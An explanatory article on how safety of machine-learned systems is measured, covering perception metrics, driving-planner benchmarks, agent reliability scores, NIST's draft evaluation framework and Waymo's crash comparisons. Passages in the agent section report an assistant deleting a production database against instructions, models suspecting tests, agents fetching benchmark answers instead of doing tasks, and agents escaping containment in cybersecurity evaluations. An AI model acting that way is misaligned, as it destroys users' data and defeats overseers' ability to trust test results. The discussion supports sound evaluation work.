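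A threshold is easier to defend when engineers derive it from what the whole system has to achieve. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, does this for a camera system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The safety analysis allows the system to miss a sign in at most two taxi operations out of 10,000. The detector examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches, and the system confirms a sign if at least six of them show one. It therefore fails only when the detector misses the sign in seven or more images. If the detector misses each image with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of failure is

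Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)^(12 − i), for i from 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. At p = 0.1 this comes to about one in 20,000, comfortably inside the target, and p could rise to about 0.124 before the system reached its limit. So a detector that misses one image in ten, which sounds alarming, would be good enough.

The images are not independent, however, because they show the same sign in the same light a fraction of a second apart. In the extreme case, where the detector misses either every image or none, the system would fail in 10% of operations, 500 times the target. Pai accepts that the independence assumption is false and uses it only to set requirements. Engineers must then check the system against those requirements on realistic image sequences, because a detector could meet the 10% limit on separate images while the warning system fell far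 short of its target. The analysis leaves out false alarms and covers only the warning to the crew, not automatic braking.

### When component scores mislead

Pai's example shows a component with a poor score inside an adequate system, but a component with a good score inside an unsafe system is more dangerous. *EPSM* (2025) describes a simulated approach to a junction in which a car's detector misses one vehicle, coming from the left, and that vehicle causes a collision. The detector's F1 score stays between 0.76 and 0.93 because it finds most of the other vehicles. One constructed scenario doesn't show how often a detector scores well despite missing a critical vehicle, but this is a natural result of counting every object equally.

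Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, convert each error into its effect on driving. For a missed object, they calculate the hardest braking the car would have needed to avoid it. If the object is stationary, the car is travelling at speed v, the distance is R and the reaction time is t, the required deceleration is

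a = v²/(2(R − vt))

If a car travelling at 10 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, detects a stopped vehicle 50 metres ahead, it needs to brake at about 1.1 m/s², which passengers would barely feel. If the detector misses the vehicle until it is 10 metres away, the car needs to brake at 7.1 m/s², close to an emergency stop. Missing a parked car in another lane for the same four seconds would lower the detector's recall by the same amount but require no braking.

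One metric for phantom objects is the speed a car would lose by braking for them. In one recording, a tracker reported a nonexistent object about 20 metres ahead for 19 seconds. Braking for it would have been mild at every moment, but would have slowed the car by 7.2 m/s (26 km/h) in total. A metric that assessed each frame separately would not have shown a serious error.

On two public datasets, 65% to 93% of the errors fell below the thresholds Kaul and colleagues chose for a critical error. By this measure, most errors that reduce a detector's score matter little for safety. The calculation assumes the car moves as it did in the recording, and the team says the method can't replace tests in which the car responds to what it detects.

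Such tests offer a way to choose between component metrics. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports how closely several detector scores tracked the collision rate in a closed-loop simulation. The correlation was 0.70 for mean average precision (a standard score), 0.81 for the score used by the nuScenes driving benchmark, and 0.93 for the paper's own version. That version adds a penalty when the detector places an object farther away than it is, or fails to cover the whole of it as seen from the car. Standard scores treat a truck placed a metre too far away like one placed a metre too near, although only the first error makes a collision more likely.

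Liao and colleagues also used a related measure in training, giving more weight to the near side of each object, and cut the collision rate of a complete driving model by nearly 30%. Both results come from the team that designed the measures, so independent tests would be welcome. But checking a component metric against system outcomes is the right approach, and many developers could do the same.

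### Open-loop and closed-loop tests of driving planners

Planners raise the same problem one stage later. In open-loop tests, which use a fixed recording, testers typically measure how far the planned path is from the one a human driver took. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, compared this with closed-loop simulation. They used nuPlan, a benchmark built from 1,300 hours of real driving, which gives scores out of 100:

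| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop, recorded traffic | Closed-loop, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rules for following the car ahead | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| Small learned network | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Extended rules | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| Extended rules plus learned corrections | 84 | 93 | 92 |

The learned network's only inputs are the centre line of its route and its own recent movement. It had the best open-loop score of any planner in the comparison, even though it receives no information about other road users. In closed loop its small errors accumulated, and in one example it drifted off the road. The simple rule-based planner sometimes took a different lane from the human driver, which greatly lowered its open-loop score but did no harm.

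*Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents the nuPlan benchmark, cautions that the rule-based planner may have an unfair advantage because the simulated traffic follows similar rules. This can't be the main reason it beat the learned network, since its margin was even wider when the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements.

Researchers have since improved open-loop tests by checking plans for collisions and progress, as NAVSIM does. Wang and colleagues compared published results with scores from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop simulation. Distance from the human path had no significant correlation with the closed-loop score across seven planners, while the NAVSIM score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with it across eight. This is a large improvement, although with only eight planners the 95% confidence interval for the NAVSIM correlation runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.98.

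SafeDrive's results show why the two rankings differ. Of the eight planners, it was the best at avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping its distance in time from other vehicles. It came third on NAVSIM and fifth in closed loop on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to excessive caution, since Bench2Drive penalises slow driving more heavily. The lower rank doesn't mean SafeDrive is less safe than the planners above it, because the closed-loop score also measures progress. A buyer who cared only about collisions would want to see safety and progress scored separately.

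A high correlation is also poor evidence of how well any planner drives. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether leading models could make an ordinary turn. On NAVSIM, four of the models planned turns that passed a strict rule 86% to 95% of the time. When the same models drove through turns in three closed-loop simulators, they passed a more relaxed rule 9% to 68% of the time. Replays of the human drives passed 88% to 100% of the time. About a tenth of the models' failures were collisions with other vehicles. More often, the car left the road or hit something beside it.

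To find the cause, Gao and colleagues rotated the car by 4 degrees as it entered the junction. When the rotation was toward a model's weaker side, it caused failures in about a fifth to a third of the turns that the model otherwise passed. They also corrected each plan for the car's heading error, which rescued about half of the failed turns they tried, while a correction of the same size in a random direction rescued almost none. NAVSIM starts every plan at or near a position the human driver reached, so it can't show how a model handles its own small mistakes.

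Closed-loop tests can reveal other hidden dependencies. *Driving on Memory* (2026) found that a camera-based planner's lead over two planners without cameras grew substantially in closed loop, even over the same short period. One reason is that the planners lost access to the car's true recorded motion after the first step. But closed-loop results also depend on the simulator and on the controller that turns plans into steering. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, therefore recommends at least one test on real recordings and one in which the traffic reacts. This seems sensible, as long as the two results are not averaged.

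### The costs of many metrics

Each of these problems is a reason to add another metric, but each added metric increases the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a developer runs 12 independent checks on a system with no faults, and each check has a 5% chance of reporting one. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. If the checks overlap, the chance is lower, though rarely as low as 5%. The developer can restore an overall rate of about 5% by allowing each check a false-alarm rate of only 0.4%, but the checks will then require stronger evidence to report a fault and will miss more real ones.

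The same arithmetic applies to apparent improvements. If an update changes nothing and the developer compares it with the old version on 12 measures, there is a 46% chance that at least one shows a "significant" improvement. The developer can then report only that one in a press release. Readers can guard against this only if the developer named the main metrics before the test and published all the results afterwards.

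Some metrics also stop being informative. All eight planners in Wang and colleagues' comparison scored at least 99.9 out of 100 for comfort, and a formula using only collisions, road-keeping and progress predicted the closed-loop ranking as well as the full NAVSIM score did. They suggest using such metrics to diagnose faults but not to rank planners. Dropping them altogether would be unwise, because a later planner might do badly on them.

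Developers may also optimise for the score. The last planner in the nuPlan table is an unusually clear example. The benchmark's controller uses only the first two seconds of a plan, but the open-loop test scores all eight. Dauner and colleagues therefore kept the rule-based plan for the first two seconds and applied learned corrections to the rest. This doubled the open-loop score from 42 to 84 without changing the driving. An early version won the 2023 nuPlan competition. The researchers disclosed the method and used it to argue that open-loop and closed-loop tests measure different skills.

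Wang and colleagues expect separate scores to be harder to game than a single total. They are probably right, but the hybrid planner did well on two separate scores by tailoring each part of its plan to the test that scored it.

Gaming can also happen without any such design. Five of the models that Gao and colleagues tested had a "home" benchmark, on which their developers had trained them or reported results. On average, these models passed 64% of turns on their home benchmark and 36% on the other two. Some were not trained on the scenes in their home benchmark, but their developers may have kept whichever version scored best on it. A purchaser would learn more from a test that the developer had no chance to use.

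## Testing AI agents and general-purpose models

An AI agent uses a language model to choose and carry out a series of steps, such as searching the web, opening files and changing records in a database. Most agent benchmarks report only the share of tasks the agent completes. A developer who sees a score of 80% can't tell whether the agent fails the same tasks on every run, or whether its failures are badly formatted answers or deleted files.

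*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve further metrics under four headings taken from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task, and robustness is whether it copes with changed conditions. Predictability is whether its stated confidence is a good guide to its results, and safety is how often and how badly it breaks rules.

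### How the twelve metrics work

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. The 165 questions they used from GAIA require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. In the τ-bench tasks, the agent handles customer service for an airline, talking to a simulated customer and issuing refunds or changing bookings. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the remaining 26. Each agent attempted every task five times.

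The table gives the lowest and highest GAIA scores among the 15 models, from Princeton's *Benchmark* page for that test. Every metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Metric | What it measures | Range on GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail | 0.58–0.84 |
| Trajectory consistency, mix | Whether repeated runs use the same kinds of action | 0.71–0.90 |
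| Trajectory consistency, order | Whether they use them in the same order | 0.53–0.79 |
| Resource consistency | Whether repeated runs take similar time and money | 0.54–0.77 |
| Fault robustness | Share of accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.62–1.00 |
| Environment robustness | Share kept when data formats and tool names change | 0.91–1.00 |
| Prompt robustness | Share kept when the request is reworded | 0.66–1.00 |
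| Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate | 0.38–0.97 |
| Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on tasks the agent gets right | 0.57–0.80 |
| Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result | 0.49–0.84 |
| Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.98–1.00 |
| Harm severity | How mild the broken rules were | 0.50–1.00 |

All 15 agents were better at repeating the mix of actions than the order. They also varied in how much work they did. GPT-5.5's resource score of 0.61 on GAIA corresponds to a standard deviation of about half the average cost, so a company would struggle to budget for the agent. These figures may overstate the agents' consistency, because the testers set the temperature, which controls deliberate randomness in a model's output, to zero where the model allowed it. The remaining variation came from sources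 such as rounding differences on busy servers, and a developer who uses a higher temperature may see more.

To test prompt robustness, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each request five times with the kinds of typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments that ordinary users write. According to Princeton's *Provider* page for Google, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept only 69% of its GAIA accuracy on the reworded questions, while the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash kept 88%. For most of the leading models, rewording reduced accuracy less on τ-bench, perhaps because an airline request leads to only a few possible actions, whereas an agent that misreads a research question can search for the wrong thing. However, a reworded question is not always as hard as the original. In one published example, the original question is about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, but the reworded version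 names Paris, so the agent has one less step to complete.

The high scores for fault robustness are weak evidence that agents handle failing tools well. The testers injected a fault, such as a timeout or a server error, into 20% of the agent's calls to its tools. But in the published pseudocode, the test software retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovering, so the agent receives an error in only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). Agents may well cope with more frequent errors, but a harsher test would be needed to show it.

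To measure predictability, the testers asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after every task. Newer models are generally better calibrated, and Rabanser and colleagues single out Claude Opus 4.5 on GAIA. But a model's confidence can match its average success rate without distinguishing the tasks it gets right from those it gets wrong. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, calibration on GAIA rose from 0.63 to 0.79, while discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Having a person check only the low-confidence answers would therefore help less with the newer model, although it makes far fewer mistakes.

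### What the models scored

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, using the Brier score as the measure of predictability. The final version of the study added four newer models: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. According to the team's public dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team had not yet evaluated Claude Opus 4.8. The GPT-5.5 scores below come from Princeton's *Agent* page for that model.

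| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, GAIA | 52.5% | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GAIA | 76.2% | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, GAIA | 79.2% | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.5, GAIA | 62.8% | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, τ-bench | 71.8% | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
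| Gemini 3.1 Pro, τ-bench | 82.1% | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, τ-bench | 80.8% | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5, τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

GPT-5.5 has the table's highest overall score on τ-bench, but on GAIA it is barely ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. A buyer therefore can't assume that an agent reliable at one kind of work will be reliable at another.

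Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro, for example, accuracy on GAIA rose by 24 percentage points and overall reliability by 0.04. Part of that contrast arises because robustness, which makes up a third of the overall reliability score, was already 0.91 for the older model and had little room to rise. The low consistency scores are stronger evidence that reliability has lagged, because they had plenty of room to improve.

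The metrics are also less independent of accuracy than the team intended. An agent that always reports 100% confidence gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy. On τ-bench, where all the agents were badly overconfident, the four Gemini models' predictability scores were within about 0.06 of their accuracy. Some of the improvement in predictability on this benchmark may just be improvement in accuracy.

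### When consistent failure scores well

The formula for outcome consistency on a single task is

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent's score is the average over all tasks. If it succeeds in every run of a task it scores 1, and if it succeeds in half of them it scores 0. A success rate of 0.9 gives (1.8 − 1)², or 0.64. A success rate of 0.1 gives (0.2 − 1)², which is also 0.64, so the metric rewards steady failure as much as steady success.

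An inaccurate model can score as high for consistency as an accurate one. Claude 3 Haiku, the least accurate of the 15 models, answered 12.9% of the GAIA questions correctly and scored 0.84 for outcome consistency. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the same consistency score but answered 79.2% correctly. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page lists a τ-bench accuracy of 20.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.76, while its *GPT-5.2* page lists 60.3% and 0.80. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways of solving a task. Some of the difference is probably due to smaller models failing the same tasks every time.

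The metric is still useful alongside accuracy. Suppose two agents each have an accuracy of 60%. The first always completes the same 60% of tasks, so it scores 1, and its developer can identify the other 40% and assign them to people. The second has a 60% chance of success on every task, so it scores 0.04, and nobody can tell in advance which customers it will fail. The team also uses this point to answer the objection that a capable enough model would be reliable anyway. They accept that a perfectly accurate model would be reliable, but current models are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks.

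Five runs per task give only a rough measure of consistency. An agent that succeeds half the time will sometimes succeed or fail all five times by chance, so its expected score is 0.2 instead of 0. Princeton chose to describe the observed runs, not estimate the underlying success rate, so its scores are not directly comparable with those from tests that use more runs. Scores in the preprint are not comparable either, because an error in the earlier formula gave every task a score of 0 unless all its runs had the same outcome. This made agents look less consistent than they were.

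How much consistency matters depends on how people use the agent. If its failures are independent, an agent with a 90% success rate will complete eight tasks in a row only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). Developers can make the same agent look better by counting a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. With a 50% success rate, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 97%, while the chance of five successes is 3%. The 97% figure may be the relevant one for a programmer who can discard bad suggestions, but an airline whose agent issues refunds without review needs the 3% figure, since every customer gets only one attempt.

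Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would score well on consistency but be of little use, and an agent that varies its steps may find a way around an unexpected obstacle. They suggest leaving out the trajectory metrics for such uses, which is reasonable if the developer decides to do so before seeing the scores.

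### Why safety stays out of the average

On τ-bench, GPT-4o read the record of each conversation and looked for broken rules, such as changing a booking without permission, refunding the wrong amount or failing to verify the customer's identity. Wrong amounts were the most common violation. Each violation received a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 according to its severity, and the worst one in a task determined that task's weight. The safety score is

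1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average weight in those tasks)

An agent that causes the worst kind of harm in 1% of tasks gets a safety score of 0.99 (1 − 0.01 × 1), the same as an agent that makes a minor mistake in 4% of tasks. If the first agent scored 0.80 under each of the other three headings, including safety in the average would raise its overall score from 0.80 to about 0.85. Rabanser and colleagues therefore exclude safety from the overall score and treat any decline in it as a violation of a hard constraint.

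The separation is sensible, but a minimum safety score would not solve the problem, because a score of 0.99 would pass almost any minimum. A company would do better to limit how often the most severe violations may occur. The 26 airline tasks are too few to support a strict limit. If an agent behaved the same way each time it repeated a task and committed no violations, the zero-failure bound would still only put an upper limit of about 11% on its violation rate.

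Because the overall score leaves out safety, an agent that keeps breaking rules can still get a respectable score. Claude 3 Haiku has an overall reliability of 0.70 on τ-bench, even though it broke at least one rule in about 64% of cases. Anyone who uses the overall score therefore has to read the safety score too. The language model that judges whether rules were broken may also be wrong, and the team lists its reliance on that model as a limitation.

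Rabanser and colleagues argue that their metrics would have given early warning of real incidents. In one, a coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to. They expect that a test of error severity would have revealed the risk of irreversible actions, and that rewording the instruction would have shown whether the assistant still obeyed it. Their argument is plausible, but they made it after the event and did not test the assistant. Tests would have revealed the danger only if they gave the assistant a database it could delete.

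### What a reliability claim needs

Scores like these describe how an agent did on a benchmark. To claim that it is reliable in use, a developer also needs a failure definition, an operating envelope and evidence, which *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) calls the "reliability triangle". A claim that lacks any of the three is not meaningful.

The definition of failure has to cover how the system works as well as what it produces. An airline agent fails if it refunds the right amount to a customer whose identity it never checked. Pan and colleagues go further and count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was invalid. They count a system as successful when it recognises that it lacks support for an answer and declines or asks a person. This removes the incentive to guess, but testers would also need to check that the requests for help were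 justified. Otherwise an agent could raise its reliability score by referring every difficult case to the staff whose workload it was meant to reduce.

The operating envelope serves the same purpose as a vehicle's operational design domain (ODD). It states who will use the system, what inputs they will give it, which tools the system relies on, and what changes and attacks it should withstand. It has to describe the whole system, because a fault can arise from the interaction of parts that each work on their own. In one of Pan and colleagues' examples, no single component appears to have failed, but a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it.

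Adding a second agent to check the first may help less than developers expect. Pan and colleagues cite research in which agents based on the same model tended to fail together, much like the separately written programs that Butler and Finelli described.

The evidence comes from tests before release and monitoring afterwards, and it applies only while the conditions it depends on stay materially the same. When a developer changes the model, prompt, tools or workflow, Pan and colleagues want the change recorded and the affected parts tested again. They would also treat each lasting change that an agent learns from experience as a new version.

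A company's test evidence can also become outdated even when nobody has changed the host program's code. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, points out that an assistant's behaviour can change when the supplier releases a new version of the language model or someone updates the documents from which the assistant retrieves its answers. Zhou proposes keeping a fixed set of questions with known good answers and rerunning it over time. This can catch a fault that an update introduces into the answers to those questions, but not one that affects only other questions.

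A full retest after every edit to a prompt would take a lot of work. Pan and colleagues ask only for the affected parts to be retested, but it is hard to know which parts those are. In conventional software, an engineer can often trace which functions use a changed line. A sentence added to a language model's instructions can affect any of its answers, so a developer who retests only the behaviour they meant to change is assuming that the rest stayed the same. Rerunning a small, varied sample of all the earlier tests would check that assumption with little work.

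### NIST's draft method for designing evaluations

NIST, the US standards institute, has proposed a procedure for deciding what to test. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced the draft on 7 August and invited comments until 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The draft covers language models and agents as well as older kinds of machine learning, and organisations can apply it as needed.

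*NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) summarises the four stages of NIST's framework. An organisation first states its objectives and organises the evaluation around them. It then defines and constructs the measurements, applies them, and finally synthesises and interrogates the results. The resulting assessment, called a TEVV-Athlon, puts the system through "Events" and "Tools" that produce data on "Blocks", each of which relates to a concept the organisation wants to measure.

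An airline, for example, might need to decide whether to let an agent issue refunds of up to $500 without approval. It could choose correct amounts, identity checks and consistency as the concepts to measure. It might then collect data on them from simulated conversations, a trial in which its own staff play customers, and a review of past cases. In the last stage, it would ask whether the results justify the decision. They might support automatic refunds for simple cancellations but not for disputed charges.

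The draft contains no list of tests that every system must pass. Marks, a consultant on technology risk, welcomes this because he has seen organisations become good at showing that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. He also notes that NIST warns against optimising a system for a benchmark and recommends several complementary methods, including real-world testing. He suggests that managers ask what an evaluation was meant to find out, why it used the measurements it did, which assumptions affected the results and what it left out.

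When suppliers design their own evaluations, customers can't easily compare the results, and a supplier might choose objectives that its product already meets. A sector could reduce these problems by agreeing on a few common tests and leaving the rest to each organisation. NIST has separately drafted guidance on automated benchmarks for language models, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and put it out for comment until 31 March 2026.

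### Uses that nobody can list

Both the reliability triangle and the NIST draft rely on someone being able to describe the intended use. A driverless shuttle can stay on a mapped loop, but people may ask a general-purpose model to draft a contract, explain a blood test or repair a program, possibly all in one conversation. Its developer can't list every use in advance, let alone estimate how common each will be. The coverage figures and exposure weights that work for a vehicle therefore have no obvious equivalent for a general-purpose model.

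One response is to evaluate the product built on the model. Zhou describes a clinical research platform with an assistant meant to answer questions about the software and its documentation. This gives testers a manageable set of topics, but users can still ask for anything, including a diagnosis. The tests therefore also have to check that the assistant refuses or redirects out-of-scope questions. This resembles ISO's advice to test a vehicle beyond the boundary of its ODD, but is harder to apply to an assistant. A vehicle can measure rainfall, while an assistant has to judge from the wording whether a question about a trial's dosing schedule concerns the software or a patient.

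Testers can vary the conditions more widely for the general-purpose model itself. Rabanser and colleagues want benchmarks that generate new cases by renaming fields, reordering responses and injecting faults, and want testers to repeat them at regular intervals. NIST's *ARIA Participation and CoRIx* describes an instrument for measuring "contextual robustness", or how well a system keeps working across real-world contexts and different users' expectations. The instrument reports a tree of results instead of a single score, with more detail at each level, so a reader can trace a poor summary result back to its source. Both methods can show that performance depends on context, but they can't cover contexts the testers didn't think of.

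Evidence from real use fills some of this gap because users supply a variety of tasks. A developer could draw a random sample of these tasks, with suitable privacy protection, and have people check the results. Unlike a collection of complaints, the sample would include mistakes that users never noticed. Pan and colleagues stress that incident reports need a measure of exposure, such as the number of tasks or tool calls. Ten wrongful refunds would be alarming in 1,000 conversations but much less so in 10 million.

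However, a random sample often misses rare harms, and it covers only current users. If an assistant popular with programmers becomes popular with hospital staff, its good record will be weak evidence of how well it answers medical questions. The developer also gets this evidence only after release, when mistakes affect real people. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations first run an agent in a sandboxed pilot, where its actions have no outside effect, and set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving it into full use.

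### Models that suspect a test

Testing also relies on the system behaving in use as it did in the test. A valve doesn't respond to being tested, but a language model reads its instructions and surroundings, which may contain clues that it is in a test. In 2026, developers reported in system cards, the documents they publish about new models, that some models wrote during tests that they suspected they were being tested. This does not by itself show that the models would have acted differently outside a test, but testers can no longer assume that they would have acted the same.

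Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 5% of the tasks it treats as real and never breaks it when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 80% of test runs, testers will measure a violation rate of 1%. If it never suspects a test in real use, the rate there will be 5%.

A clean record is weaker evidence if the agent suspected it was being tested. By the rule of three, 300 independent runs without a violation support an upper limit of about 1% on the violation rate. If the agent suspected a test in 240 of them, a cautious assessor might count only the other 60, which support a limit of about 5%. Even that limit may be too low, since an agent could respond to a clue that it is being tested without mentioning it.

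A model's suspicion that it is being tested would not bias the measured rate if it arose as often in real use as in tests, and in the same kinds of task. Developers could therefore count how often the model states this suspicion in ordinary use as well as in tests. If it did so often in tests but rarely in use, that would be a reason to distrust the test results.

Some clues that identify a benchmark are easy to remove. Princeton found that its software passed GAIA's attached files to agents with the benchmark's name in the file path, and removed the name. The team also found many cases in which an agent went straight to a website that hosted the answers, so it blocked access to common sites of that kind. It did not establish that the file paths had prompted those visits, but the findings show how a test setting can reveal which benchmark is being run, and how an agent can then obtain a correct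 answer without doing the task.

Testers can make the settings more realistic by using ordinary file names, plausible customers, working tools and records with the usual gaps and errors, or by replaying tasks that real users have already set. They can also compare versions of a test that differ only in how realistic they look. If the agent breaks more rules in the more realistic version, the results from the other version probably understate the risk. Matching results are reassuring, although both versions may contain a clue that the testers overlooked and that shows the agent it is being tested.

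Realistic tests can be dangerous when the agent has real tools. Pan and colleagues refer to 2026 cybersecurity evaluations in which agents got past their containment or used available network connections to affect real systems, with the usual safeguards reduced or switched off. Connecting an agent to the live internet to make a test convincing therefore creates some of the risk the test was meant to measure. A good imitation of the internet is safer, but it is expensive to build and the agent may recognise it as fake.

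Monitoring real use requires no simulation and is the most direct way to check whether test results carry over. If an airline's agent refunded the wrong amount in 1% of simulated conversations, and auditors find the same error in 5% of a random sample of real ones, the test was misleading, whatever the cause. A few hundred audited conversations would be enough to detect a difference of that size. No affordable audit would be large enough for violations that happen once in a million conversations, so developers have to restrict what the agent can do, for example by requiring a person to approve large refunds.

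## Crash records as evidence about automated driving

By June 2026, Waymo's taxis had travelled 271.3 million miles without a human driver, enough to compare them with human drivers on several measures. Most published results use lagging metrics, which count harm that has already happened, such as injuries. Developers and regulators also track leading metrics, such as near misses and hard braking, which should indicate risk before harm occurs.

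### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers for Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The crash counts come from reports it must file with NHTSA, and anyone can download the data. Waymo includes crashes regardless of fault and classifies each by the worst injury to anyone involved, inside or outside the car. For each outcome, it estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance.

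The counts below follow from the reductions Waymo reports. The intervals allow for chance in Waymo's count but treat the human rate as exact.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

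The reduction varies a lot by type of crash. These are the main types among crashes with a reported injury:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 15 | 404 | 96% |
| Single vehicle | 2 | 72 | 97% |
| Pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 88 | 169 | 48% |

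Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. The category covers both hitting the vehicle ahead and being hit from behind, which may be more likely when a car brakes unexpectedly. Waymo had 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, compared with an expected 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Two peer-reviewed studies by Waymo's researchers established the method. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) covered 7.1 million miles. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the 2024 study found 80% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark but only 55% fewer police-reported crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) extended the work to 56.7 million miles and eleven crash types, and again found the largest reduction at intersections.

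### What the human benchmark includes

The reductions depend on the human crash rate as much as on Waymo's. Waymo calculates the human rate from police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It then weights each area by the share of its own driving done there.

Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two elsewhere, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. If a taxi fleet does 70% of its driving downtown, the benchmark weighted to match is 4.8. If the fleet has one injury crash per million miles, its rate is 64% below the city average and 79% below the weighted benchmark. The weighted benchmark is fairer because it reflects where the taxis drive, but it does not correct for the time of day. Human crash rates are higher late at night, and Waymo has only annual averages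 for how much people drive in each area.

The weighting helps explain why the results differ so much between cities. Waymo's injury crash rate ranges only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The gap between Waymo's 90% reduction in San Francisco and its 65% reduction in Los Angeles therefore reflects the difference in human rates more than any difference in how its cars drive in the two cities.

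Another adjustment accounts for injury crashes that people never report to the police, which NHTSA estimates are 32% of all injury crashes. Without this adjustment, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo does not adjust for underreporting when it compares serious-injury or airbag-deployment crashes, so those comparisons probably understate its advantage.

Comparisons can also mislead when they use different units. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but involves two crashed vehicles. Waymo counts its own crashed vehicles, so the matching human figure is crashed vehicles per mile. In 2022, the national rate was 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, compared with 1.9 crashes per million miles. Using the crash rate as the human benchmark would make any driverless fleet look much worse than it was.

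Nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California carried no passenger, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Human-driven cars always have at least one person aboard who could be injured. This difference probably explains some of the reduction in injuries, but it can't explain most of it, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard and Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is just as large.

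Empty miles matter more in estimates of the total effect on a city. If a taxi drives two miles to replace one mile in a private car, an 82% reduction per mile becomes a 64% reduction per trip. Waymo would have to drive more than five times the distance it replaced before it caused more injuries than it prevented.

The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and cars without the latest safety equipment. To account for the equipment, researchers at the insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that they found 92% fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo than for drivers overall and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent models, so newer equipment made little difference to the comparison.

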